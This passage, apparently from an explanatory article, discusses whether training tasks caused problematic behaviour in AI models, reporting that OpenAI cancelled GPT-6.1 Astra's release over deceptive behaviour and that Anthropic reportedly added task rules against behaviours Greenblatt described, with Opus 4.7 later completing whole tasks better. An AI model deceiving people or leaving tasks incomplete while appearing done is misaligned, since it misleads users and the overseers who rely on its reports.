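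Developers can investigate that question by changing the training and comparing the results. OpenAI had not yet found the root cause of GPT-6.1 Astra's problems when it canceled the release, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Outsiders have only indirect evidence. One commenter had heard from a company that supplies training tasks to Anthropic that new rules were meant to prevent some of the behaviors Greenblatt described. Opus 4.7 came out soon afterwards, and the commenter found it better at completing whole tasks. This improvement would be expected if the training tasks had caused the problem, but Opus 4.7 may have differed from Opus 4.6 in many other ways.
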